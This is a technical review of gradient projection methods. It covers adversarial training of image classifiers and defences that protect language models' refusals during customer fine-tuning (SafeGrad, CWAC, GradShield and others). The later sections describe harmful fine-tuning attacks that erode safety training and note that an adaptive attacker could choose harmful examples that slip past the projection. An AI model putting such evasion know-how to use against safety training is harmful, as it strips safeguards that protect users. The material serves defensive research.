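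## Gradient projection in adversarial training

Adversarial training uses deliberately perturbed inputs. Researchers have used gradient projection to stop this training from collapsing, which leaves a model that resists only weak attacks. They have also used related corrections to balance accuracy on clean and perturbed images.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of each input. For images, the limit $\varepsilon$ on $\delta$ usually applies to each pixel value separately. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon=8/255$, about 3% of the range from black to white.

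Finding the exact worst perturbation is impractical for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with an attack. The cheapest common choice is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell\big).$$

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) explains that this is the exact solution if the loss changes linearly with the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by recalculating the gradient after each of several smaller steps. PGD-10 takes ten steps, so training requires roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

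### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks often works well for a while and then fails abruptly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Within one pass through the data, the classifier's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still resisted FGSM.

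Adversarial training with FGSM can reduce the training loss by bending the loss surface so that FGSM overshoots, without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose that, along the attack's direction, the loss rises by $4u(1-u)$, where $u$ is the fraction of the allowed perturbation that the attacker uses. FGSM jumps straight to $u=1$, where the rise is zero. After two steps, an attack with steps of a quarter of the limit reaches $u=1/2$, where the rise is 1.

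Mehouachi and Jabari link the failure to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, even if most of them hardly affect the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If 30 of them have equal-sized gradients and the rest have gradients near zero, the cosine between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation is about $\sqrt{30/3072}\approx0.1$. About 99% of the perturbation's squared length then lies in directions where the linear approximation predicts no change, so its effect on the loss there depends on curvature. In their experiments, training did not collapse when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest entry, but the resulting models were less robust to standard pixel-wise attacks.

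Pan repeated the FGSM run and saved the parameters every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero. Pan also evaluated models along a straight line from a running average of the parameters to the collapsed parameters. Robustness fell by about 70% or more, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so minimising it did almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

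### Gradient masking

After the collapse, the model looked misleadingly robust even under some multi-step attacks. Pan found that accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with three small steps, while PGD-10 defeated the model. This is an example of gradient masking, which keeps gradient-based attacks from finding harmful perturbations.

Masking can arise without any change in a model's predictions. If a two-class model scores the correct class 2 higher than the other, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that difference has size $1/(1+e^2)\approx0.12$. Multiplying both scores by 50 for every input leaves every prediction the same, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the difference is now 100, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the model's confidence to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. An attacker can recover the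 useful gradient by dividing the scores by 50 or by attacking the score difference directly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unhelpful to attackers. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Researchers therefore need to test defences with adaptive attacks and look for warning signs, such as an attack without gradients succeeding more often than one with them, or accuracy staying high when the attacker may make much larger changes.

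Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Two of the attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One of these is targeted, meaning that it tries to push the image into particular wrong classes. A third attack searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients. AutoAttack is much harder to pass than PGD alone, but it is still a fixed attack.

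### Subspace Adversarial Training

Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, tried to prevent catastrophic overfitting by restricting the parameters to a subspace. They had noticed that before the collapse, the average gradient over a batch was small only because the gradients of individual examples mostly cancelled each other. At the collapse, the average length of these individual gradients jumped. Lowering the learning rate beforehand slowed this growth and postponed the collapse, but did not prevent it.

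Their method, Sub-AT, has two phases. For CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks, it works as follows:

1. Train with FGSM from a random starting perturbation. Save the initial parameters and then two checkpoints in each of the first 65 passes through the data, which makes 131 checkpoints.
2. Subtract the average checkpoint from each one and find the 80 perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. These become the columns of $P$.
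3. Return to the initial parameters and train again on one-step attacks, replacing every gradient $g$ by its subspace projection $PP^\top g$.

In the second phase, the network's approximately 11 million parameters can move from their starting point only along combinations of those 80 directions. These directions work much better than random ones because the network has already learned by moving along them. Varying the number of directions between 50 and 100 changed the best robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. The checkpoints must come from before the collapse, so the trainer needs some idea of when it will happen.

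Li and colleagues tested the models at radius 8/255 with PGD-50, which they restarted ten times from different random points, and with AutoAttack. In the table, "best" means the checkpoint that did best on validation images, and "final" is an average over the last five passes:

| Training method | Best, PGD-50 | Best, AutoAttack | Final, AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no projection | 39.95% | 37.55% | 0.00% | 1.6 |
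| Sub-AT, trained at 8/255 | 48.22% | 44.20% | 43.89% | 1.0 |
| Sub-AT, trained at 16/255 | 51.46% | 46.11% | 46.03% | 1.0 |
| PGD-10, no projection | 50.79% | 47.29% | 41.08% | 7.0 |

Sub-AT prevented the collapse and took one-seventh as long as PGD-10 training. The paper's headline result of over 51% comes from the third row, where the training perturbations were twice as large as the test perturbations. This figure is the accuracy measured against PGD-50 and does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. AutoAttack reduced it to 46.11%, so PGD-50 had failed to find an existing harmful perturbation for at least 5.35% of the test images. The best PGD-10 checkpoint also scored higher than the best Sub-AT checkpoint under AutoAttack, reversing their order under PGD-50.

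PGD-10 training lost its lead by the end because of robust overfitting, in which robustness to new images gradually declines as training continues. Projection reduced this decline too. Li and colleagues restarted PGD-10 training inside a subspace defined by 120 directions from a PGD-10 run, and the fall in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and final models shrank from 6.21 points to 0.49. One-step training at radius 16/255 in the same subspace did better still, at 49.14%, though finding the subspace made it slower than ordinary Sub-AT.

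Pan's measurements suggest why the projection might work. If the training loss barely changes as the parameters drift towards the collapsed model, ordinary training won't pull them back. Projection blocks this drift unless it lies in the subspace spanned by the recorded directions. The method doesn't guarantee that it lies outside, and a different network or a larger radius could produce a subspace that includes a route to collapse.

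Later work has moved on to other remedies. *SORA* (2026) lists several families, including random noise in the attack and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's own remedy, which also uses the training trajectory, keeps a running average of the parameters and resets them to that average if validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a loss that keeps the outputs on clean and perturbed images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, but four runs are too few to rule out a substantial risk of collapse. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the average itself drifts.

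Pan followed the test conditions of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast training methods, and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18. The best earlier fast method in that comparison reached 50.10%. Both scores are well above Sub-AT's, but the training recipes differ in more than how they treat overfitting.

### Conflicts between clean and adversarial gradients

Adversarial training has to balance accuracy on clean images against accuracy on perturbed ones. A common approach is to average the gradient of the loss on clean images, $g_c$, and the gradient on perturbed images, $g_a$, with fixed weights. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that this works badly when the two gradients point in different directions.

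They measure conflict by

$$\mu=\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1-\cos\phi),$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. Expanding $\|g_a-g_c\|^2$ shows that $\mu\le\tfrac12\|g_a-g_c\|^2$. For small perturbations, the difference between the gradients is roughly proportional to the perturbation, so the upper bound grows with the square of the attack radius. An upper bound cannot show that the conflict itself grows. For that, Xue and colleagues rely on experiments, including one with a linear classifier for which they could calculate the worst perturbation exactly. There, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically with the radius.

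Their method, CA-AT, keeps the update within a fixed angle of the clean gradient. With a threshold $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it uses

$$g_*=\begin{cases}g_a+\dfrac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_c\|}\left(\dfrac{\gamma\sin\phi}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-\cos\phi\right)g_c & \text{if }\cos\phi\le\gamma,\\[3mm] g_c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $\gamma=0$, the first line is the conflict projection described earlier, with the clean gradient as the reference. The main experiments used $\gamma=0.8$, which requires much closer agreement. If $g_c=(1,0)$ and $g_a=(0,1)$, the rule gives $(1.33,\,1)$, whose cosine with the clean gradient is exactly 0.8. The nearest vector to $g_a$ with that cosine is $(0.48,\,0.36)$, so CA-AT is not strictly a projection. It adds clean gradient until the angle is small enough, which makes the step longer. When the gradients already agree closely, the second line discards the adversarial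 gradient.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CA-AT raised clean accuracy from 82.39% to 86.59% compared with equal weighting, and accuracy under PGD at radius 8/255 from 47.03% to 74.42%. Accuracy was only 35.17% under AutoAttack, however, so the PGD figure overstates the model's robustness. Pan's comparison lists 44.33% for ordinary PGD training with the same architecture, though with different training settings.

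The results also show one of the warning signs of masking. When Xue and colleagues raised the attack radius from 8/255 to 32/255, about an eighth of each pixel's full range, PGD accuracy fell only to 70.33%. They argued that masking was not the explanation because CA-AT also did better than equal weighting against Square, an attack that uses no gradients. But in the same test, a model with no adversarial training kept 70.3% accuracy, more than the 68.08% of the model trained with equal weighting. Square was too weak in this test to defeat an undefended model, so CA-AT's result against it is poor evidence that its robustness is real.

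The threshold gave some control over the balance between the two goals. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.09% but reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 24.72%. Xue and colleagues also report gains on CIFAR-100 in tests that included AutoAttack, but these were smaller than their gains against PGD on CIFAR-10.

### ExGrad

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and often subtracts the clean gradient. It starts with $g_c$, $g_a$ and a third gradient, $g_w$, from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP perturbs both the images and the parameters to raise the loss, calculates the gradient at that point, and then restores the parameters.

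For every batch, ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient and measures how it changes the margin on the perturbed images, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. It undoes each trial step and combines the gradients into

$$g=\beta_c g_c+\beta_a g_a+\beta_w g_w,\qquad \beta_c+\beta_a+\beta_w=1,\qquad \|\beta\|\le R .$$

A small solver picks the coefficients that should improve the margins most, with extra weight on images that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. The coefficients may be negative, and a larger $R$ allows them to differ more. The solver finds the best coefficients for a linear prediction of the margins, so the actual step may improve them less than predicted.

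In nearly every batch after the start of training, the solver gave the clean gradient a negative coefficient. At $R=1$, typical coefficients were about $-0.33$, $0.60$ and $0.73$. The complete update still usually didn't point against the clean gradient, because the other two gradients also contain part of it. In the last 50 passes through the data, the update pointed against the clean gradient in fewer than 1% of batches at $R=1$, but in 22% at $R=1.2$.

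The main results for CIFAR-10, with a network called WRN-28-4, were:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, $R=0.8$ | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, $R=1.0$ | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, $R=1.2$ | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

As $R$ rises, the model does better against PGD and worse against AutoAttack. The solver optimises margins on images that PGD has perturbed, so some of the gain seems specific to that attack. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method's response depends on the attack. For every method, they also chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic and favours models that resist PGD well.

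At $R=0.8$, the AutoAttack gain over AWP is 0.18 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the same setting raised AutoAttack accuracy from 25.78% to 27.53% and clean accuracy from 53.96% to 57.80%. Each epoch took 1.45 times as long as with AWP.

### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

These methods fall far short of the record for robust accuracy, partly because the researchers tested them on small networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack at radius 8/255. As of July 2026, the most robust was a much larger network, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse. It classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists another team's WideResNet-94-16 first.

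A quarter of the images are therefore still misclassified under a known attack at this small radius. Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on clean images, where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Across the leaderboard, robust models averaged 7.6 points below ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

### DeepDefense and zero first-order change

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, change the loss instead of the parameter gradient. At several layers of the network, they add a penalty that is smallest when the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's features points in the same direction as the features themselves. The reasoning is easiest to follow at the input. If $\nabla_x\ell$ is parallel to the image $x$, then any perturbation $\delta$ at right angles to $x$ satisfies

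$$\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta=0 .$$

The paper's proposition concludes that the model is robust to such perturbations, because the first-order change in the loss vanishes. This is a first-order guarantee, and curvature can defeat it. Along a direction with zero slope and curvature $c$, a perturbation of length $t$ changes the loss by $\tfrac12ct^2$. With $c=1000$ and $t=8/255$, the rise is

$$\tfrac12\times1000\times\left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2\approx0.49 .$$

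A two-class model with an initial cross-entropy loss of 0.3 gives the correct class a probability of 74%. After the rise, that probability is 45%, so the prediction is wrong. A certificate would need a limit on the curvature throughout the allowed region, which the proposition does not provide.

That example needs a curvature of 1000 because the perturbation's total length is only 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation about 55 times as long, and a curvature of about 0.33 along that direction is enough for the same rise.

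Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations parallel to the image mostly strengthen existing features, but attackers can also choose directions that are neither parallel nor perpendicular to it. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x=(0.9,\,0.1)$, and the gradient of the loss is $2x=(1.8,\,0.2)$. Adding 0.03 to both pixels raises the loss by 0.06 to first order. This change increases one pixel by about 3% and the other by 30%, so it does not simply rescale the image.

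The alignment was also much weaker on new images. The average cosine between gradients and features in the trained layers was about 0.93 on training images but about 0.54 on test images. At a cosine of 0.54, 84% of the gradient's length still lies in the directions the method is meant to flatten.

Lin and colleagues tested a small network on CIFAR-10 images that all the compared models classified correctly without an attack. Their accuracies under four attacks were:

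| Attack | No defence | PGD adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack, as reported | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

DeepDefense looks far more robust than adversarial training under PGD but less robust under targeted APGD. A model is only as robust as its worst result, so the fairest comparison uses the most successful attack on each. Across the paper's gradient-based attacks, the lowest accuracy was 21.63% for adversarial training and 19.35% for DeepDefense. This difference is smaller than the variation between DeepDefense's runs, so its large advantage under PGD seems to come from gradient masking.

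The AutoAttack row cannot be correct under the same settings as the others. AutoAttack includes APGD, so a model with 0.12% accuracy under APGD cannot have 86.34% under AutoAttack.

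## Protecting safety training during fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes a safety-trained language model on a customer's data controls the optimiser but doesn't know which examples are harmful. Many defences also assume the provider has a small trusted set of harmful requests paired with refusals, which plays the same role as the trusted sample in FLTrust.

Simple ways of using the trusted examples become much less effective when a large share of the upload is harmful. SafeInstr mixes the examples into the customer's data, while Lisa alternates between the two datasets and penalises large changes to the parameters. Yi and colleagues found that when the harmful share of the upload rose from 5% to 25%, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.1% to 37.5% with SafeInstr and from 13.1% to 44.5% with Lisa. They attribute this to conflict between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient,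 and designed SafeGrad to remove that conflict at every step.

### How SafeGrad works

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient $r$ on a batch of trusted examples.
3. If $g\cdot r<0$, apply conflict projection to $g$ with $r$ as the reference, which gives $\tilde g$. Otherwise keep $\tilde g=g$.
4. Update the model with $\tilde g+\rho r$, where $\rho$ is normally 1.

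The safety loss could simply reward the model for producing the refusals in the trusted set. SafeGrad instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the original model:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_w p_{\theta_0}(w|x)\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(w|x)}{p_\theta(w|x)}\Big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original parameters, $x$ is text from the trusted set, and $w$ is a possible next word. This loss uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the words of one written refusal.

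When the gradients conflict, projection makes $\tilde g$ orthogonal to the safety-loss gradient $r$, so $(\tilde g+\rho r)\cdot r=\rho\|r\|^2$. A small descent step with learning rate $\gamma$ therefore changes the safety loss by $-\gamma\rho\|r\|^2$ to first order. Yi and colleagues don't bound the remainder, and this result applies only to the loss on trusted examples.

It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Suppose $r=(0.1,-0.2)$ and the projected gradient is $(2,1)$, which is perpendicular to $r$. Adding $r$ gives $(2.1,0.8)$. AdamW's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, so it follows $(1,1)$ instead. Since $(1,1)\cdot r=-0.1$, the safety loss rises to first order.

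### Results with up to a quarter of the data harmful

The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The customer's dataset had 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful requests with compliant answers. The provider had 100 trusted examples. A separate classifier then judged the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts, and the harmful score is the percentage it flagged as unsafe:

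| Defence | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Average over five shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 49.36% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 32.84% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 22.84% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.02% |

SafeGrad's score barely changed as the share of harmful fine-tuning data rose. Its accuracy on the reviews averaged 93.71%, compared with 94.29% without a defence. SafeGrad also did well on news classification and school maths, and on two larger models.

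The conditions favoured the defence because the safety gradient was well matched to both the attack and the test. The harmful training examples and the trusted refusals both came from an expanded version of the BeaverTails dataset, and the test prompts came from BeaverTails too. Yi and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, such as a customer who knows about the projection and picks harmful examples whose gradients barely conflict with the provider's safety gradient.

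### Which part of SafeGrad did the work

SafeGrad differs from SafeInstr in its projection, its safety loss and the weight it gives to safety. Of these, the safety loss has the clearest effect. At 20% harmful data, replacing SafeGrad's KL loss with ordinary training on refusals raised the harmful score from 4.4% to 11.7%. With only ten trusted examples and 10% harmful data, the same change raised it from 4.6% to 31.5%. The KL loss uses more GPU memory because the provider must also run the original model. Fine-tuning took 27.7 gigabyte-hours with it, 14.4 with the ordinary safety loss and 7.3 without a defence.

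With the ordinary loss, SafeGrad still did much better than SafeInstr, which scored 32.7% at 20% harmful data. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection. SafeInstr adds 100 trusted examples to the customer's 1,000, so the safety gradient gets about a tenth of the weight of the customer's gradient, while SafeGrad gives both gradients a weight of 1 before projecting.

Yi and colleagues do not report a run with the KL loss at the same weight but without the projection, so their results do not show how much the projection contributed.

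The size of the measured conflict suggests a small contribution, though it can't settle the question. At 25% harmful data the cosine was only $-0.05$, as noted earlier. Since projecting $g$ is the same as adding $\lambda r$ to it, SafeGrad's update during a conflict is

$$g+(\rho+\lambda)r,\qquad \lambda=|\cos\phi|\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|r\|}.$$

If the safety gradient and the customer's gradient are equally long, a cosine of $-0.05$ raises the weight on safety from 1 to 1.05. If the customer's gradient is twenty times as long, the weight rises to 2. Yi and colleagues do not report the lengths. In their experiments, raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4% to 3.4%. The exact weight on safety therefore seems to matter little, but all of these runs included the projection.

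The KL loss also changes what a conflict means. It is zero at the start of fine-tuning, its lowest possible value, so $r$ is zero too and there is nothing to project. Near the start, $r\approx H(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $H$ describes the curvature of the KL loss and has no negative directions. After one plain gradient step, $\theta-\theta_0=-\gamma g$. If the customer's gradient stays about the same, then

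$$g\cdot r\approx-\gamma\,g^\top Hg\le0 .$$

Any persistent gradient that changes the model's answers to the trusted prompts will therefore tend to conflict with $r$, even if the customer's data is harmless. In this phase the projection slows the model's movement away from its original answers but does not detect harmful intent.

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of $+0.02$ on data with no harmful examples, but they don't specify which safety loss they used. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports that both harmful and harmless data produce gradients that reduce safety, even with the defences SafeInstr and AsFT. A provider therefore cannot treat a conflict as proof that a customer is malicious.

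### How SafeGrad did in later tests

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, used SafeGrad as a baseline for their own defence. The test is not fully independent, since one researcher worked on both papers, but the conditions were different. Liu and colleagues trained all the model's parameters, whereas Yi and colleagues had used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model. They also used a different classifier to judge the answers. With 10% harmful data, the harmful scores were:

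| Model and task | No defence | Lisa | SafeGrad | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, film reviews | 34.2% | 18.7% | 16.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama3-8B, news | 31.0% | 22.7% | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3-8B, maths | 27.6% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, maths | 27.3% | 32.2% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maths | 27.3% | 17.2% | 17.3% | 11.3% |

SafeGrad helped in every row, though Lisa clearly beat it on maths with Llama3-8B. It helped much less than in the original paper, where its average score on Llama3-8B with film reviews was 2.92%. Part of this difference may come from the classifier or from answers that were unsafe for other reasons, since an undefended Llama3-8B scored 15.1% after training on maths data with no harmful examples. Making 20% of the data harmful raised that score by 12.9 points without a defence and by 5.1 points with SafeGrad, so SafeGrad prevented about 60% of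 the increase.

SafeGrad also helped less on harmful prompts from other collections. With 10% harmful data, it reduced the harmful score by 9.1 points on BeaverTails but by only 5.3 points on another benchmark, HarmBench. We would expect this if the safety gradient depends partly on the kind of requests in the trusted set.

Surgery adds a penalty instead of projecting gradients. Attention heads control how strongly each word draws on earlier ones, and the penalty discourages them from concentrating more on a single word for harmful answers than for refusals. This method needs examples of both harmful answers and refusals. In the timing comparison, training took 0.24 hours with Surgery, 1.47 with SafeGrad and 0.19 without a defence.

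### Removing capability directions from safety updates

Projection can also protect a model's general abilities during safety training, which often makes models worse at other tasks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called OGPSA. It corrects the safety gradient and uses gradients on general tasks as the reference, reversing the roles in SafeGrad.

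OGPSA computes a gradient $g_i$ for each of several general abilities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then uses subspace projection to remove these directions from the safety gradient, leaving $\tilde g_{\text{safe}}$. The projection also removes the part of a safety update that would have improved those abilities. Sun and colleagues prove that, among unit vectors perpendicular to every $g_i$, $-\tilde g_{\text{safe}}/\|\tilde g_{\text{safe}}\|$ reduces the safety loss fastest to first order. The projected step also leaves the loss $L_i$ on each ability unchanged to first order, but the paper gives no explicit bound on the remainder. If $L_i$ is $L$-smooth, the inequality used earlier for Byzantine workers limits the increase from one step to $\frac L2\gamma^2\|\tilde g_{\text{safe}}\|^2$, but these increases can add up over a training run. Sun and colleagues state that they do not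 guarantee that all abilities are preserved.

Even the first-order statement holds only while the reference gradients are current. In one experiment, safety training reduced accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 3.33% to 1.57%. OGPSA kept accuracy at 3.35% when it recalculated the reference directions every five steps. When it never recalculated them, accuracy fell to 1.50%, about the same as without the projection.

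On Llama3.1-8B, OGPSA raised the "average gain" after two stages of safety training from 19.74% to 32.98%. This headline figure averages the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a small absolute change on a very hard test can dominate it. The rise in SimpleQA accuracy from 0.28% to 3.28% accounts for more than the whole improvement. OGPSA also raised the instruction-following score from 43.3% to 57.7%, but lowered the score on WildChat, a safety test, from 59.4% to 45.8%.

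### Null-space projection

A different approach is to keep a layer's outputs unchanged on chosen inputs. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use it to protect general abilities while training for safety with reinforcement learning. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$, and the columns of $K$ are the inputs it receives when the model reads general text. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

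$$(W+\Delta)K=WK .$$

This equality holds exactly for a step of any size, with no error from curvature, but only for a linear layer and only on the stored inputs.

In practice, few directions leave every stored output exactly unchanged. Niu and colleagues therefore keep the directions in which $KK^\top$ has an eigenvalue below $\tau=0.0005$, meaning that the stored inputs barely vary along them. They project each safety gradient onto those directions. A short calculation gives the error for the layer:

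$$\|\Delta K\|_F\le\sqrt{\tau}\,\|\Delta\|_F\approx0.022\,\|\Delta\|_F ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The error is small for a small update, but it can grow during training and pass on to later layers. General text unlike the stored examples may also use directions that the projection leaves free.

Niu and colleagues also prove that, for some positive learning rate, the projected step does not worsen the safety objective. The theorem does not give that learning rate or the size of any safety improvement. In their experiments on Llama3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 7.50% to 0.18%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 63.79% to 63.64%. Using more general text to build the projection protected abilities better but reduced the safety gains, because it left fewer directions for safety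 training to use.

The same projection can protect a model's refusals during fine-tuning on a customer's data if the stored inputs come from harmful prompts. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) tested a null-space defence on language models trained further on harmless instructions. Harmful and harmless prompts stayed largely distinguishable, although the best threshold for separating them shifted.

### Constraining weights and activations together

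*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CWAC, a method that combines null-space projection with a second constraint. CWAC records the inputs $X$ to one type of layer while the original model refuses harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, it projects the gradient for that type of layer so that the weight change $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W X\approx0$.

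The projection covers only one linear layer in each block of the model, so changes elsewhere can still alter that layer's inputs. CWAC therefore also penalises changes in the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder breaks these activations into many features, and the penalty applies to the 100 most closely tied to refusals.

The theoretical argument considers a layer with output $f(Wh)$, where $h$ is its input. If the weights change by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta h$, the exact change before applying $f$ is

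$$W_0\Delta h+\Delta W h_0+\Delta W\Delta h .$$

Peng and colleagues drop the last term and the curvature of $f$, then bound the remaining first-order change in the output $y$:

$$\|\Delta y\|\le\|f'(W_0h_0)\|_\infty\big(\|W_0\|\,\|\Delta h\|+\|\Delta W\|\,\|h_0\|\big).$$

They conclude that a defence must limit both $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$. The bound shows why limiting both helps, but a large upper bound does not prove that a model with only one constraint will become unsafe.

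On a stored harmful prompt, CWAC's projection makes $\Delta W h_0$ nearly zero but doesn't limit the size of $\Delta W$. The term omitted from the derivation, $\Delta W\Delta h$, can then be the largest remaining effect of the weight change. The activation penalty may keep $\Delta h$ small, but it acts on selected features and sets no fixed limit. CWAC therefore has a first-order argument for its design but no proven bound on how much the trained model's refusals can change.

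CWAC did well in the experiments. With Llama-2-7B and 5% harmful data, it reduced the harmful score from 72.7% to 10.5%, and with 50% harmful data from 82.0% to 30.8%. The evidence for combining the constraints is less consistent:

| Model | Weight constraint only | Activation constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.1% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.3% | 31.9% | 23.8% |

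These are average harmful scores over three tasks. On Mistral-7B, the weight constraint did better alone. Peng and colleagues mainly tested direct harmful requests and left stronger jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) to future work. They did not compare CWAC with SafeGrad.

### GradShield

A provider can also use the safety gradient to decide which examples to discard. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each of the customer's examples by how much a step on it would weaken refusals. As a measure of safety, they take a harmful prompt and subtract the model's score for starting its answer with "Sure" from its score for starting with "I", as in "I cannot help". Call this difference $S$. An example $x$ then receives the score

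$$h(x)=u\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_0,x)\big)\cdot\nabla S(\theta_0),$$

where $u$ is the optimiser's rule for turning a gradient into an update. Training moves the parameters along $-u$, so a positive score predicts a fall in $S$.

SafeGrad uses a similar inner product but keeps the part of an example's gradient that is perpendicular to the safety gradient, which discarding the example would remove. In the spam filter, that perpendicular part built the backdoor despite conflict projection. Discarding conflicting messages at the start would have removed the poison completely. *Antibody* gives suspected harmful examples less weight during fine-tuning instead of discarding them. Before the customer's data arrives, it also trains the model so that its loss on harmful examples is relatively flat.

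Hu and colleagues prove a theorem about the effect of removing one example. Let $S^*_{-x}$ and $S^*$ be the final safety scores without and with example $x$, averaged over safety prompts. For $n$ training steps with a small constant learning rate $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb E[S^*_{-x}]-\mathbb E[S^*]=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[u(\nabla\ell(\theta,x))\cdot\nabla S(\theta)\big]+O(n\gamma^2).$$

The theorem assumes that $S$ is differentiable and the optimiser's updates are bounded. The proof also requires that two training runs differing by one example stay within order $\gamma$ of each other, which holds only under further smoothness assumptions.

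The main term is of order $\gamma$, so the remainder is smaller only if $n\gamma$ times an unknown constant is small. The main experiments made three passes over 1,100 examples in batches of eight, which is about 410 steps. With $\gamma=0.0001$, $n\gamma$ is about 0.04. The constant depends on curvature and the size of the updates, among other things, so the error is not necessarily 4%.

GradShield's practical score is also simpler than the one in its theorem. The theorem's score averages over safety prompts and over all the parameter values that training passes through, but the practical score uses one prompt and only the original parameters. Scores from a single prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with averages over nine others. This supports using one prompt but does not test whether the scores remain accurate as the model changes.

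GradShield first fine-tunes on all the data and checks the resulting model for safety. If the model fails, GradShield computes the scores and fits one or two bell curves to them to choose a threshold. It then removes the examples that score above the threshold and trains again from the original model. It can repeat the search, and it rejects the request if no threshold gives a safe and useful model.

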